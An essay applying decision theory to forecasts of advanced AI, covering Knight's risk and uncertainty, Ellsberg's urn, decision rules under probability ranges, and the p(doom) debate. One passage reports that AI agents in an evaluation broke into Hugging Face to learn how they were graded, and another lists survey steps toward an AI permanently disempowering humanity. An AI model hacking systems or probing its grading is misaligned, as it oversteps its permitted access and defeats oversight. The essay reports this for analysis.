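# Kinds of uncertainty in forecasts of advanced AI, and how far to trust the experts

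## Decision problems, forecasts and the kinds of uncertainty

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence predict what AI systems much more advanced than today's will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and what the consequences will be. Governments and companies use these forecasts to decide on research funding, safety rules and investments, and individuals use them to decide what to study. The forecasts differ, sometimes by decades, and most forecasters admit they are unsure.

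People can be unsure in several ways, though. They may know everything that could happen but not the odds. They may have overlooked a possible outcome or a possible response. Or they may have odds from an expert and not know whether to believe the expert. It helps to know which problem one has, because better data on the odds will not reveal an overlooked outcome or response. Decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose, has names for these problems. Economists, statisticians, psychologists and philosophers have worked on it since the middle of the twentieth century, and the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has given the fullest account of its messier cases.

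### A decision as a table

The usual first example of a decision problem is whether to take an umbrella. Hansson (1994), in the textbook *Decision Theory*, writes this choice as a table. The rows are the options, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds an outcome and its utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the person choosing.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
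|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry clothes, heavy suitcase (15) | Dry clothes, heavy suitcase (15) |
| Leave the umbrella | Soaked clothes, light suitcase (0) | Dry clothes, light suitcase (18) |

A traveler who knew that it would rain would compare 15 with 0 and be done. A traveler who does not know can multiply each utility by the probability of its column and add up the row. The result is the option's expected utility: p₁×u₁ + p₂×u₂, and so on for as many columns as there are. With a 10 percent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella scores 0.1×0 + 0.9×18 = 16.2 against a sure 15, so the umbrella stays at home. With a 50 percent chance it scores only 9, and the umbrella comes along. The two options tie when the chance of rain is one in six. (Anyone confident that the chance is higher than that can stop looking at weather reports.)

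The sum requires a complete list of options, a complete list of states, a utility for every cell and a probability for every column. Hansson notes that in real life the list of options is usually open, since a person deciding what to do this evening can always think of something else. Theorists close the list because a problem with an open one generally has no definitive solution. Hansson also dislikes the standard name for the columns, "states of nature," because they include other people's decisions, which make up a large part of the columns in the case of AI.

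Many choices, unlike taking an umbrella when it might rain, change the odds of what follows, so each option needs its own probabilities. Hansson gives the example of a student who values passing an exam at 10 and having to read the textbook at −5. Whether she passes or fails, she is 5 points better off if she hasn't read the book, so a calculation that uses the same probability of passing for both options will always favour not reading. But that ignores the fact that reading improves her chances. When each option has its own probability of passing, she should read the book if doing so raises her chance of passing by more than 50 percentage points.

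The usual argument for maximizing expected utility is that luck evens out over many events. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, making belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year. Hansson points out that this argument fails for rare or unique events. Suppose one option carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people, and another a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody choosing between the options knows which will end with fewer dead, and the case taken in isolation gives no compelling reason to go by the average. There is more reason to do so when the choice is one of a large group of decisions that all follow one rule, as in the regulation of chemicals, but it is hard to see what group the arrival of advanced AI would belong to.

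### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists classify decisions by how much the chooser knows about the probabilities of the columns. Under certainty, only one column matters. Under risk, the chooser knows the options, the outcomes and all the probabilities. Under uncertainty, the chooser knows the probabilities only partly. When Hansson left his umbrella at home one morning, for example, he knew only that the chance of rain was between 5 and 99 percent. Under ignorance, the chooser knows what could happen but nothing about how likely it is. The labels vary a little from book to book. Luce and Raiffa's influential 1957 textbook used "uncertainty" for what Hansson calls ignorance, and had no name for partial knowledge of the probabilities, which is probably what people have in most decisions.

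Almost nothing counts as risk in the strict sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the only clear cases are textbook ones with dice and coins that everybody takes to be fair. Treating a real decision as a decision under risk is a deliberate simplification, and some simplifications are safer than others. An engineer with long records of a component's failures can take the failure rate as known. An expert's numerical guess about the failure rate of a new type of component will need much more revision as experience comes in.

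Partial knowledge often takes the form of a range, and whether a range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. That range doesn't determine the better choice in the umbrella table, because it includes one in six, the probability at which the options tie. A range from 0.2 to 0.4 would determine it, and nobody would have to agree on a single figure. When a range leaves the choice open, several competing decision rules can be applied without single probabilities.

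The split between risk and uncertainty goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why businesses make profits. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight 1921) uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Knight thought the two so different that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all." He argued that profit comes from unmeasurable uncertainty, because businesses can plan for measured risks and perfect competition would remove any profit from them. Measurement, in his view, requires a group of similar cases, such as the thousands of houses among which an insurer can count fires. When a situation is close to unique, there is nothing to count, and people act on opinion.

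Knight also conceded, though his followers tend to leave this out, that a person facing one isolated case will still turn an opinion into odds, and will feel about those odds much as about any others. So a forecast stated as a number could belong to either of Knight's two categories, and to tell which, one has to ask what the forecaster counted. Near the end of a list of the ways people differ in coping with uncertainty, Knight added, for completeness, events so revolutionary and unexpected by anyone that it would hardly be fair to call missing them an error of judgment. In such cases the event itself is missing from the table, as well as its probability.

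John Maynard Keynes (1937) made the point more bluntly sixteen years later in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his theory. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He counted as uncertain the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the social position of the owners of private wealth in 1970. On such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever." People still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. Keynes listed several habits they fall back on, including assuming that the future will resemble the present more than past experience warrants, and copying the average opinion in the hope that others know better. Two of his examples,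 the new invention and the distant social order, resemble questions people now ask about AI.

People now put probabilities on wars and commodity prices in organized tournaments, and the organizers score their forecasts on resolved questions, meaning questions whose answers are now known. One thing they look for is calibration. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent happen. Some participants, known as superforecasters, have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve fairly soon. Even if each war is unique, one forecaster's judgments form a group, and one can count how often they come true. Knight had seen this possibility and expected it to work only "within narrow limits." The tournaments suggest that he and Keynes were too pessimistic about forecasts for the next year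 or two. They give much less reason to think so about forecasts twenty years ahead, the horizon Keynes chose for copper.

### Hansson's four components

Every category from certainty to ignorance assumes that someone has already listed the rows and columns of the decision table and filled in its cells, so that only the probabilities may be missing. *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (Hansson, 1996) deals with decisions in which more is missing. Other writers call this condition deep, radical, severe or fundamental uncertainty, though their definitions differ slightly (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, 2022, *Introduction*). Hansson's later list of what can be missing, in *Uncertainty and Control* (2017), includes such basic matters as which issues the decision will settle, whether to settle them all at once, and when to decide. The 1996 article divides this uncertainty into four components.

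Uncertainty about options, which Hansson calls "uncertainty of demarcation," means not knowing all the available options or not knowing what the decision is about. His example is nuclear waste. The safest way to dispose of it may be one that nobody has thought of yet, and an engineer may discover it soon after the waste is buried. People also disagree about whether the question is where to put the waste or how a country should get its energy. This is a disagreement about the decision horizon, which is the range of questions and the period of time that a decision covers.

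Uncertainty about consequences means not knowing what an option may lead to, or how likely each outcome is. It ranges from risk through uncertainty to ignorance. A still more severe form is the unknown possibility, an outcome missing from the list. Hansson imagines a proposal to replace the common earthworm with a genetically altered one that aerates the soil better. Even if biologists tested for erosion, disease and every other specific worry and found nothing, a person could still reasonably object that there may be some harm nobody has thought of.

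Uncertainty about reliance means not knowing whether information from others can be trusted, either because the experts disagree or because people dispute who the experts are. For example, experts give exact figures for the harm from low doses of radiation, but a decision about exposure may be a decision under risk only for someone certain that those figures are right. Experts have made mistakes before, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that for a layperson the chance that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger. He adds that a person doesn't have to treat experts as infallible to be rational. That seems correct, though it leaves open how much doubt is reasonable, and a layperson can doubt too much as easily as too little.

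Uncertainty about values means that the values relevant to a decision are not precise enough to settle it. A town that plans to flood a valley for a reservoir may know exactly how much water it will gain and which rare plants it will lose, and still not know how to weigh the plants against the water. Better forecasts would not resolve this uncertainty. What follows covers the other three components, which concern forecasters and the people who rely on them.

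Hansson's 1996 scheme has four components, but he later counted eight major types of uncertainty, and other philosophers divide it differently. The components also overlap in practice, since an option that nobody has listed also has consequences that nobody has examined. The scheme is useful because each component points to a different thing to check.

### What a forecast of advanced AI is about

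The European Union's AI Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which assumes that someone can estimate the probability. In *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025) argue that we cannot always assign meaningful probabilities to the effects of AI systems. They focus on everyday uses, such as in medicine, courts and lending, rather than on human extinction, and they treat general-purpose systems, which have many possible uses, as a prime example.

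Zanotti and colleagues also borrow a way of breaking down risk from disaster planning. In an earthquake, there is the hazard (the quake), the exposure (the people and buildings in the zone) and the vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). Even a perfect prediction of the quake would not be enough to predict the number of deaths. Something similar holds for AI, though people often mistake the predicted date of a capability for the date of its consequences.

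A forecast of advanced AI contains three linked claims, about what systems will be able to do and when, what effects will follow, and what people will do in response. Forecasters often state only the first and leave the reader to supply the other two.

Suppose a health ministry must decide this year whether to open more places in medical schools. A new student takes about ten years to become a family doctor. The ministry has a forecast that by 2032 AI systems will be able to safely handle most of the consultations that family doctors now hold, without supervision.

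At the capability link, the ministry's main problem is deciding whom to rely on, because its officials cannot check the forecast date themselves. They can ask engineers who build such systems, some of whom own shares in the companies, and physicians who know what goes wrong in a consultation but may know little about machine learning. The two groups give different dates, and it is not obvious which group has the relevant expertise.

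Even if the date is right, the consequences are uncertain. Patients may get help sooner, but they may also consult far more often because consultations are free, filling hospitals with referrals. A single system could make the same mistake in every town on the same day, whereas human doctors tend to make different mistakes. The ministry can debate how probable these outcomes are, but it can't do the same for outcomes nobody has thought of.

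People's responses to the system can create or remove options, so the ministry is also uncertain about what its options are. Parliament may forbid unsupervised use, medical associations may strike, and patients may insist on a human being. The ministry's table has two rows, more places and no more places. Until somebody proposes it, the table has no row for a new profession with shorter training, whose members would examine patients by hand and leave the diagnosis to the system. Some members of parliament may say that the real decision is about what a health service is for, and that the number of places is a detail.

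The links match the kinds of uncertainty less neatly than the example suggests. The ministry relies on economists for the effects as much as on engineers for the date, and the first systems to reach the capability may do things nobody had listed. But the links still need separate treatment. Suppose the chance of the capability by 2032 is 60 percent, the chance that parliament then permits unsupervised use is 50 percent, and the chance that demand for family doctors then falls by a quarter is also 50 percent. The chance of all three is 0.6×0.5×0.5, or 15 percent. A colleague who is nearly sure of the capability and thinks permission very unlikely could reach the same 15 percent from very different estimates, and news from an AI laboratory should change the two forecasts by different amounts. If the ministry gives only ranges, say 30 to 80 percent for the capability, 20 to 80 for the permission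 and 30 to 70 for the fall in demand, the product runs from about 2 percent to about 45 percent.

Not all of these figures will be scored. The question about capability resolves in 2032, provided that somebody wrote down in advance what "safely" means and which consultations count. The figure for demand is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what happens if a stated condition is met. If parliament forbids unsupervised use, nobody will be able to check whether that figure was accurate.

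## Known outcomes with disputed probabilities

Two engineers may agree on everything a new AI system could do after its release, and so list the same options and outcomes in a decision table, but disagree about the probabilities. One might put the chance of a serious accident at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent, with no record of similar releases to settle the matter.

Bayesians, who treat a rational person's degrees of belief as probabilities, don't see this case as special. They think each engineer should choose the probability that best expresses their own belief, combine it with the utilities and act on the result, just as they would with the odds on a die. Two old puzzles suggest that this approach leaves something out.

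### Ellsberg's urn and Popper's penny

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and each of four bets on its color pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

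Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. In the account that Hansson quotes, people very often chose I and IV. Each choice looks sensible alone, but no set of probabilities fits both. Someone who chooses I over II acts as if red were more likely than black. Bets III and IV both pay on yellow, but III also pays on red and IV on black. Someone who chooses IV therefore acts as if black were more likely than red.

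People who answer this way seem to prefer odds they know. The chance of red is exactly one in three and the chance of "black or yellow" is two in three, while the chance of black alone could be anything from zero to two in three. Ellsberg concluded that an analyst has to consider how reliable a probability is as well as how high it is. A Bayesian can reply that this preference is a common mistake. People's answers show that Bayesian theory doesn't describe how many of them choose, but they don't prove that following the theory would be wrong.

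The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce raised the second puzzle in 1878, though Karl Popper gave it its best-known form. A person picks up an unfamiliar penny and, having no reason to favor either side, gives heads a probability of 1/2. The person then tosses the penny a million times and gets heads on half the tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2, so that number doesn't reflect what the person has learned about the penny. Peirce thought that to express a state of belief "no one number but two are requisite," the second depending on how much knowledge the first is based on.

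Bayesian theory does represent the weight of evidence behind a probability, by how little the probability changes when new evidence arrives. Suppose the penny now lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who started out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, and who has seen only those ten tosses, will raise their probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 11/12. For someone who had already seen a million tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the ten heads change almost nothing. But a person who hears only "1/2" cannot tell how much evidence is behind it, and forecasts of AI usually reach the public as bare percentages.

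### Ranges, weights and equal shares

One way to supply the second measure is to give the range of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, instead of a single number. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued in 1983 that people should rule out only the values that their evidence gives them reason to think too high or too low, and stay undecided among the rest. The range for the black ball runs from zero to two in three, while the range for the well-tested penny is barely wider than a point.

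A range of probabilities has an awkwardly sharp cutoff. If 20 percent is possible, it is odd for 21 percent to be impossible. Second-order probabilities, which are probabilities that a probability has a certain value, let the weight decrease gradually instead. But how sure can anyone be of the weights, and do those need weights of their own? This question already troubled David Hume. Hansson notes that a similar complaint applies to every measure of this kind, because each is meant to describe imprecision precisely. Ranges at least are easier to give, since people can usually state one but few could say how plausible they find each value between 1 and 20 percent.

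The principle of insufficient reason gives outcomes equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. A traveler who knows nothing about the weather would therefore give rain a chance of 1/2. But if the traveler lists "light rain" and "heavy rain" separately, the chance of no rain drops from 1/2 to 1/3, though the weather hasn't changed. The principle works for dice because the six faces are alike. Nobody has found an equally natural way to divide up the possible outcomes for an AI system. A company that lists "safe" and "unsafe" gets an even chance of disaster. If it lists 23 ways of being safe and one of being unsafe, it gets a chance of one in 24, or about 4 percent.

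### An example: go ahead or wait

Suppose the company must decide whether to release the system now or test it for another year. If the system is safe, releasing it now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 6, because customers lose a year of use. If it is unsafe, releasing it now is worth −100 and waiting is worth −10, because the engineers have to find the fault and rebuild. The company's experts put the chance that the system is unsafe between 1 and 20 percent, with a best estimate of 3 percent.

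If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, going ahead has an expected utility of 10 − 110p and waiting has 6 − 16p. The two are equal when 94p = 4, or p is about 4.3 percent.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Go ahead | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| 3% | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 4.3% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 20% | −12 | 2.8 |

The company should go ahead if it relies on the best estimate. But the range of probabilities includes one at which going ahead and not going ahead are equally good, as the wider range did in the umbrella example, so the company needs another rule to decide.

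The most cautious of the usual rules is maximin expected utility. It finds each option's lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities and picks the option for which that figure is highest. Here the lowest figures are 2.8 for waiting and −12 for the alternative, so the rule favors waiting. (The same rule reproduces the popular answers to Ellsberg's urn. Bet I is worth $33 on average whatever the mix of black and yellow, while bet II could be worth nothing. Bet IV is worth $67 on average whatever the mix, while bet III could be worth as little as $33.) Both options get worse as the danger rises, so only the top of the range affects the choice. Better evidence for the 3 percent estimate would make no difference unless it also brought the 20 percent estimate below 4.3 percent. A single alarmed expert can therefore determine the choice, provided the company counts that person as an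 expert.

In Ellsberg's proposed compromise, the decision-maker chooses a number ρ between 0 and 1 for their confidence in the best estimate, and scores each option as ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility in the range). Going ahead then scores 6.7ρ − 12(1 − ρ), and waiting scores 5.52ρ + 2.8(1 − ρ). Going ahead scores higher only if ρ is above about 0.93, which is a lot of confidence to have in a guess about a new kind of system. There is also no agreed way to measure ρ, so engineers who couldn't agree on p may disagree about ρ too.

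A third method uses second-order probabilities by averaging the values according to their weights and treating the result as an ordinary probability. Suppose the company gives half the weight to 3 percent, a quarter to 1 percent and a quarter to 20 percent. The average is 6.75 percent, and waiting is the better choice by 4.9 to 2.6. The average and the best estimate of 3 percent fall on opposite sides of the probability at which the two options tie, because 20 percent is much farther from 3 percent than 1 percent is.

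Under a rule from the American philosopher Isaac Levi, the company would first ask which options are best for at least some probability in the range. Both releasing the system and waiting pass this test. Levi's second test favors the option that keeps the others open until more is known. If the company waits, it can still release the system next year, but it may be unable to take the system back after release. Levi's rule therefore also favors waiting, without relying on pessimism. Hansson recommends trying several rules and comparing the results. Most of them favor waiting in this case, and the company would have to put nearly all its trust in the 3 percent figure to get a different answer.

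The choice depends on the stakes as much as on the decision rule. If the loss from an unsafe release is 1,000 instead of 100, the probability at which releasing and waiting are equally good falls to 0.4 percent. Waiting is then better at every value in the range, so the engineers don't need to settle their disagreement. They would need to if one of them thought the true probability might be one in a million. When the outcome is bad enough, the disagreement that matters is about how low the probability could be, and much of the dispute over AI catastrophe is about this.

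### The case against a number for AI catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." People in the field call such an estimate p(doom). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. A few lines later she gives Hubinger's deadline as "by 2030", about six years earlier than he said. Economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the habit of dealing with complicated questions by making up numbers.

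In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, without a date. Pinker says this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and links to a betting market. The two percentages are similar, but traders can lose money on the nomination, and its outcome will be known in 2028.

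Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), state the objection most carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept, in principle, assigning probabilities to unique events and forecasting AI risk as research, but they object to governments acting on the results. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts the open release of AI models because of a 10 percent risk must therefore be able to justify that estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do so.

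The official could point to past cases, as Knight's insurer does with house fires. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a reference class. Choosing one takes judgment even in insurance, and more in politics. When people began to ask whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could compare the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn nothing from these about whether somebody will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

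A good theory may substitute for past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often a huge one should arrive from the relation between size and frequency. Nuclear test data help them calculate how large an asteroid must be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and government. Some forecasters have estimated the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming that it must do as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address loss of control.

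That leaves personal judgment, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Estimates in one large tournament differed by a factor of at least 100 between some groups of well-informed participants. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good records on other questions don't help much, because skill at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting, say, an alien landing.

They add a statistical argument about rare events. In their example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and there the mistake barely affects the score. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened,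 it would take around a hundred million questions to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who always exaggerates rare dangers.

That conclusion is too strong. The figures are for overall scores, and looking only at the second forecaster's 1 percent forecasts is a quicker test. The true probabilities of those events average half a percent, so out of 3,000 about 15 will happen instead of 30, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. But 3,000 resolved questions about rare events is still far more than anyone could plausibly collect on AI disasters. For practical purposes, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can test whether 1 percent or 0.01 percent is the better forecast of extinction.

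Their essay also suggests that the errors are mostly overestimates, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make the estimates. They don't discuss reasons the estimates might be too low. They say that governments are using high estimates to justify restrictions, so the people who offer those estimates bear the burden of proof. Their policy conclusion depends a good deal on who bears that burden, because someone who thinks a company should prove a system safe before releasing it could accept all their points about evidence and favor the opposite policy.

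### What Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since

*AI as Normal Technology*, a much longer essay by the pair that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, extends the doubt from the probabilities to the other numbers in the table. They argue that nobody knows whether some restrictions would reduce the danger or increase it. Keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also make many products depend on the same model, so an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of them. A compromise between the two camps is unlikely to work when the remedy for one danger makes the other worse.

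They want governments to look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever camp is right. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and rules for reporting accidents. They call this approach resilience, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts it with "the false comfort of prediction." A later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, says that precaution is sometimes warranted, but that governments need a stronger justification when they restrict people before any harm has occurred.

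In the release example, this means looking for a third option to add as a row in the table. An option worth 9 if the system is safe and −5 if it isn't would beat waiting at every probability, and would beat going ahead at every probability above about 1 percent. A company that found such an option could stop arguing about p. But some decisions don't have one. A developer either publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or keeps them private, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that open release helps in their picture of the future and could be dangerous in the other one.

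Events in 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise part of their view. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), the two write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They also think the incidents support their earlier view that trouble will become visible while AI agents are still far from being able to do serious harm.

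The revision affects the earlier argument about probabilities. In 2024 they wrote that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about extinction by AI. Evidence has since changed their own beliefs about how companies behave and how fast dangerous abilities develop, and any route to extinction would involve both. This evidence doesn't establish a probability of extinction, but it makes it harder to say that no evidence bears on one.

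### Replies to the objection

The most common reply is that officials who refuse to name a probability still have to act, and their action will suit some probabilities better than others. With the utilities in the release example, going ahead makes sense on average only if the probability of danger is below 4.3 percent. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly objects to labeling some risks speculative and then giving the whole category low priority. Giving risks low priority still involves a judgment about how much weight they deserve. The same doubt about probabilities applies to claims that restricting AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor end their 2024 essay by saying that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, and there is no reference class for that either.

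This reply proves less than people sometimes think, because a choice shows at most that someone acted as if the danger were above or below a threshold, and only if we already know their utilities. A company that waits may believe the 3 percent and follow maximin expected utility, or it may believe 10 percent and follow the ordinary rule, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Still, the company can use the threshold to see which disagreements it can ignore, such as one between 8 percent and 15 percent.

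*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends numerical probabilities as a means of communication. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15 percent. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that words communicate no better, and cites an exercise in which an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "very unlikely" meant to them. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may have very different probabilities in mind and never find out.

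Forecasters can also use numerical probabilities to find where a disagreement comes from. Hickman imagines a skeptic who puts extinction by AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10 percent. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises the probability of extinction to one in a thousand, while the worrier, who had given it an 80 percent chance, raises it only to 10.2 percent. Part of their disagreement was therefore about cyberattacks, and they could have discovered that before the attack.

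The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1 percent chance, and would put extinction at one in a thousand after it, must put the overall chance of extinction at 0.01 × 0.001 or more, which is at least one in 100,000 and ten times the skeptic's original figure. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports the case for using numbers, because no one could have found the inconsistency if the skeptic had said only "negligible" and "somewhat worrying."

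Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way to supply the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, they want developers to write out each causal path from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely each step is, stating the uncertainty and how the steps depend on one another. They argue that such modeling helped make nuclear power and aviation safer. They attribute most of the uncertainty about AI to missing knowledge, partly because historical data is lacking and developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part. They expect modeling to reduce some of this uncertainty. The method looks promising for harms whose steps people have already seen, such as criminals using AI to write malware. But somebody still has to guess the probability of a step such as "the system escapes human control for good,"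 and readers may not notice that guess within a larger calculation.

### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers go further and hold that a rational person must have exact probabilities. Adam Elga argues for this in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), which begins with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, even though having one seems silly.

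The argument uses two bets on some uncertain claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person is offered one right after the other and knows in advance that both are coming. Taking both brings in $5 whether or not the claim is true, so it would be foolish to turn both down. Anyone who assigns the claim a single probability will find at least one bet favorable, because the first is favorable whenever that probability is below 60 percent and the second whenever it is above 40 percent.

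Now suppose the person has a range from 10 to 80 percent and applies maximin expected utility to each bet as it comes. At 80 percent the first bet loses $5 on average, so the person refuses it. At 10 percent the second loses $7.50 on average, so the person refuses that too and misses the guaranteed $5 from taking both. A government could do the same with two programs, one that pays off only if advanced AI turns out dangerous and one that pays off only if it turns out safe. If it judged each program separately by its worst case, it would reject both, even if the pair would be a sure gain.

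Defenders of ranges reply that the person should plan for both bets together and stick to the plan. Elga objects that someone who has already refused the first bet faces the second one alone. The money at stake is the same as if the first bet had never existed, and it is hard to see why refusing the first should make it irrational to refuse the second. Whether or not this objection is decisive, the argument is a bigger problem for certain decision rules than for ranges as a report of what the evidence supports. It also doesn't help in choosing the number, since someone who settles on either 1 percent or 99 percent passes Elga's test. An official with an exact estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction would still have to explain it to the public, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint still applies.

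### Averaging uncertain probabilities

Even people who accept second-order probabilities can get very different headline figures from the same data. The health economist Alex Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps toward a catastrophe, adapted from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Each question assumes that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that any earlier steps have happened.

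| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe for humans | 87.2% |

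Multiplying the averages gives 18.7 percent. Bates thought this misleading because it ignores how widely the answers to each question varied, so he had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3 percent, and around 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. Bates's headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean, calculated by multiplying all the results together and taking the 5,000th root. It differs from both the ordinary mean and the median, which is just below 3 percent.

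A smaller example shows why the figures differ. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10 percent or 90 percent. The product is then equally likely to be 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent. The mean is 25 percent, the same as 0.5 × 0.5, while the median and geometric mean are both 9 percent. One low value is enough to make the product low, so three of the four products are low, and the one high product raises the mean.

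Bates prefers to say that we probably live in a low-risk world, but the mean is the right figure for someone who must choose now and wants the highest expected utility. Each option's expected utility changes linearly with the probability, so averaging the results over all 5,000 simulations is the same as calculating once with the mean. If the company in the release example had faced this distribution, it would have gone ahead using the median but waited using the mean, which is well above 4.3 percent. Some commenters on an online forum also disputed the choice of average in *Dissolving AI Risk*, and suggested a geometric mean of odds or a simple mean. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the lowest answers. Bates changed answers of 0 percent to 1 percent to make the calculation possible, and a lower floor would have reduced the geometric mean further while hardly changing the simple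 mean.

The spread matters for another decision, how much to spend on finding out more. In about half of Bates's simulations the danger is below 3 percent, and there the company would gain between 1 and 4 points by going ahead instead of waiting. It can get that gain only if it learns whether the danger is that low. Bates also suggests that funders put much more effort into finding out whether the risk is high or low than into refining the average.

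These results assume that when one person answers 10 percent and another 90, the answers represent two ways the world might be, though they may be two opinions formed from the same evidence. Drawing each answer separately also assumes that the value at one step is unrelated to the value at the next. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when that is false. In the small example, if the two steps are always both low or both high, the only possible products are 1 percent and 81 percent, and the mean rises from 25 percent to 41 percent.

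## Outcomes that nobody has listed

The 42 people in Bates's survey gave widely different probabilities, but all for the same six steps. However well they judged those steps, a catastrophe that came about in some other way would not appear in any of the 5,000 simulations.

Hansson illustrates the difference with the first nuclear bomb. Its builders worried that the explosion might start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere, but their calculations convinced them that they could neglect this danger. That was a listed outcome with an uncertain probability. They could also have worried about some catastrophic effect that none of them had thought of, but no calculation could have settled that worry, because they had no specific effect to calculate. Extinction by AI is also a listed outcome, since people know to ask about it even though they dispute its probability.

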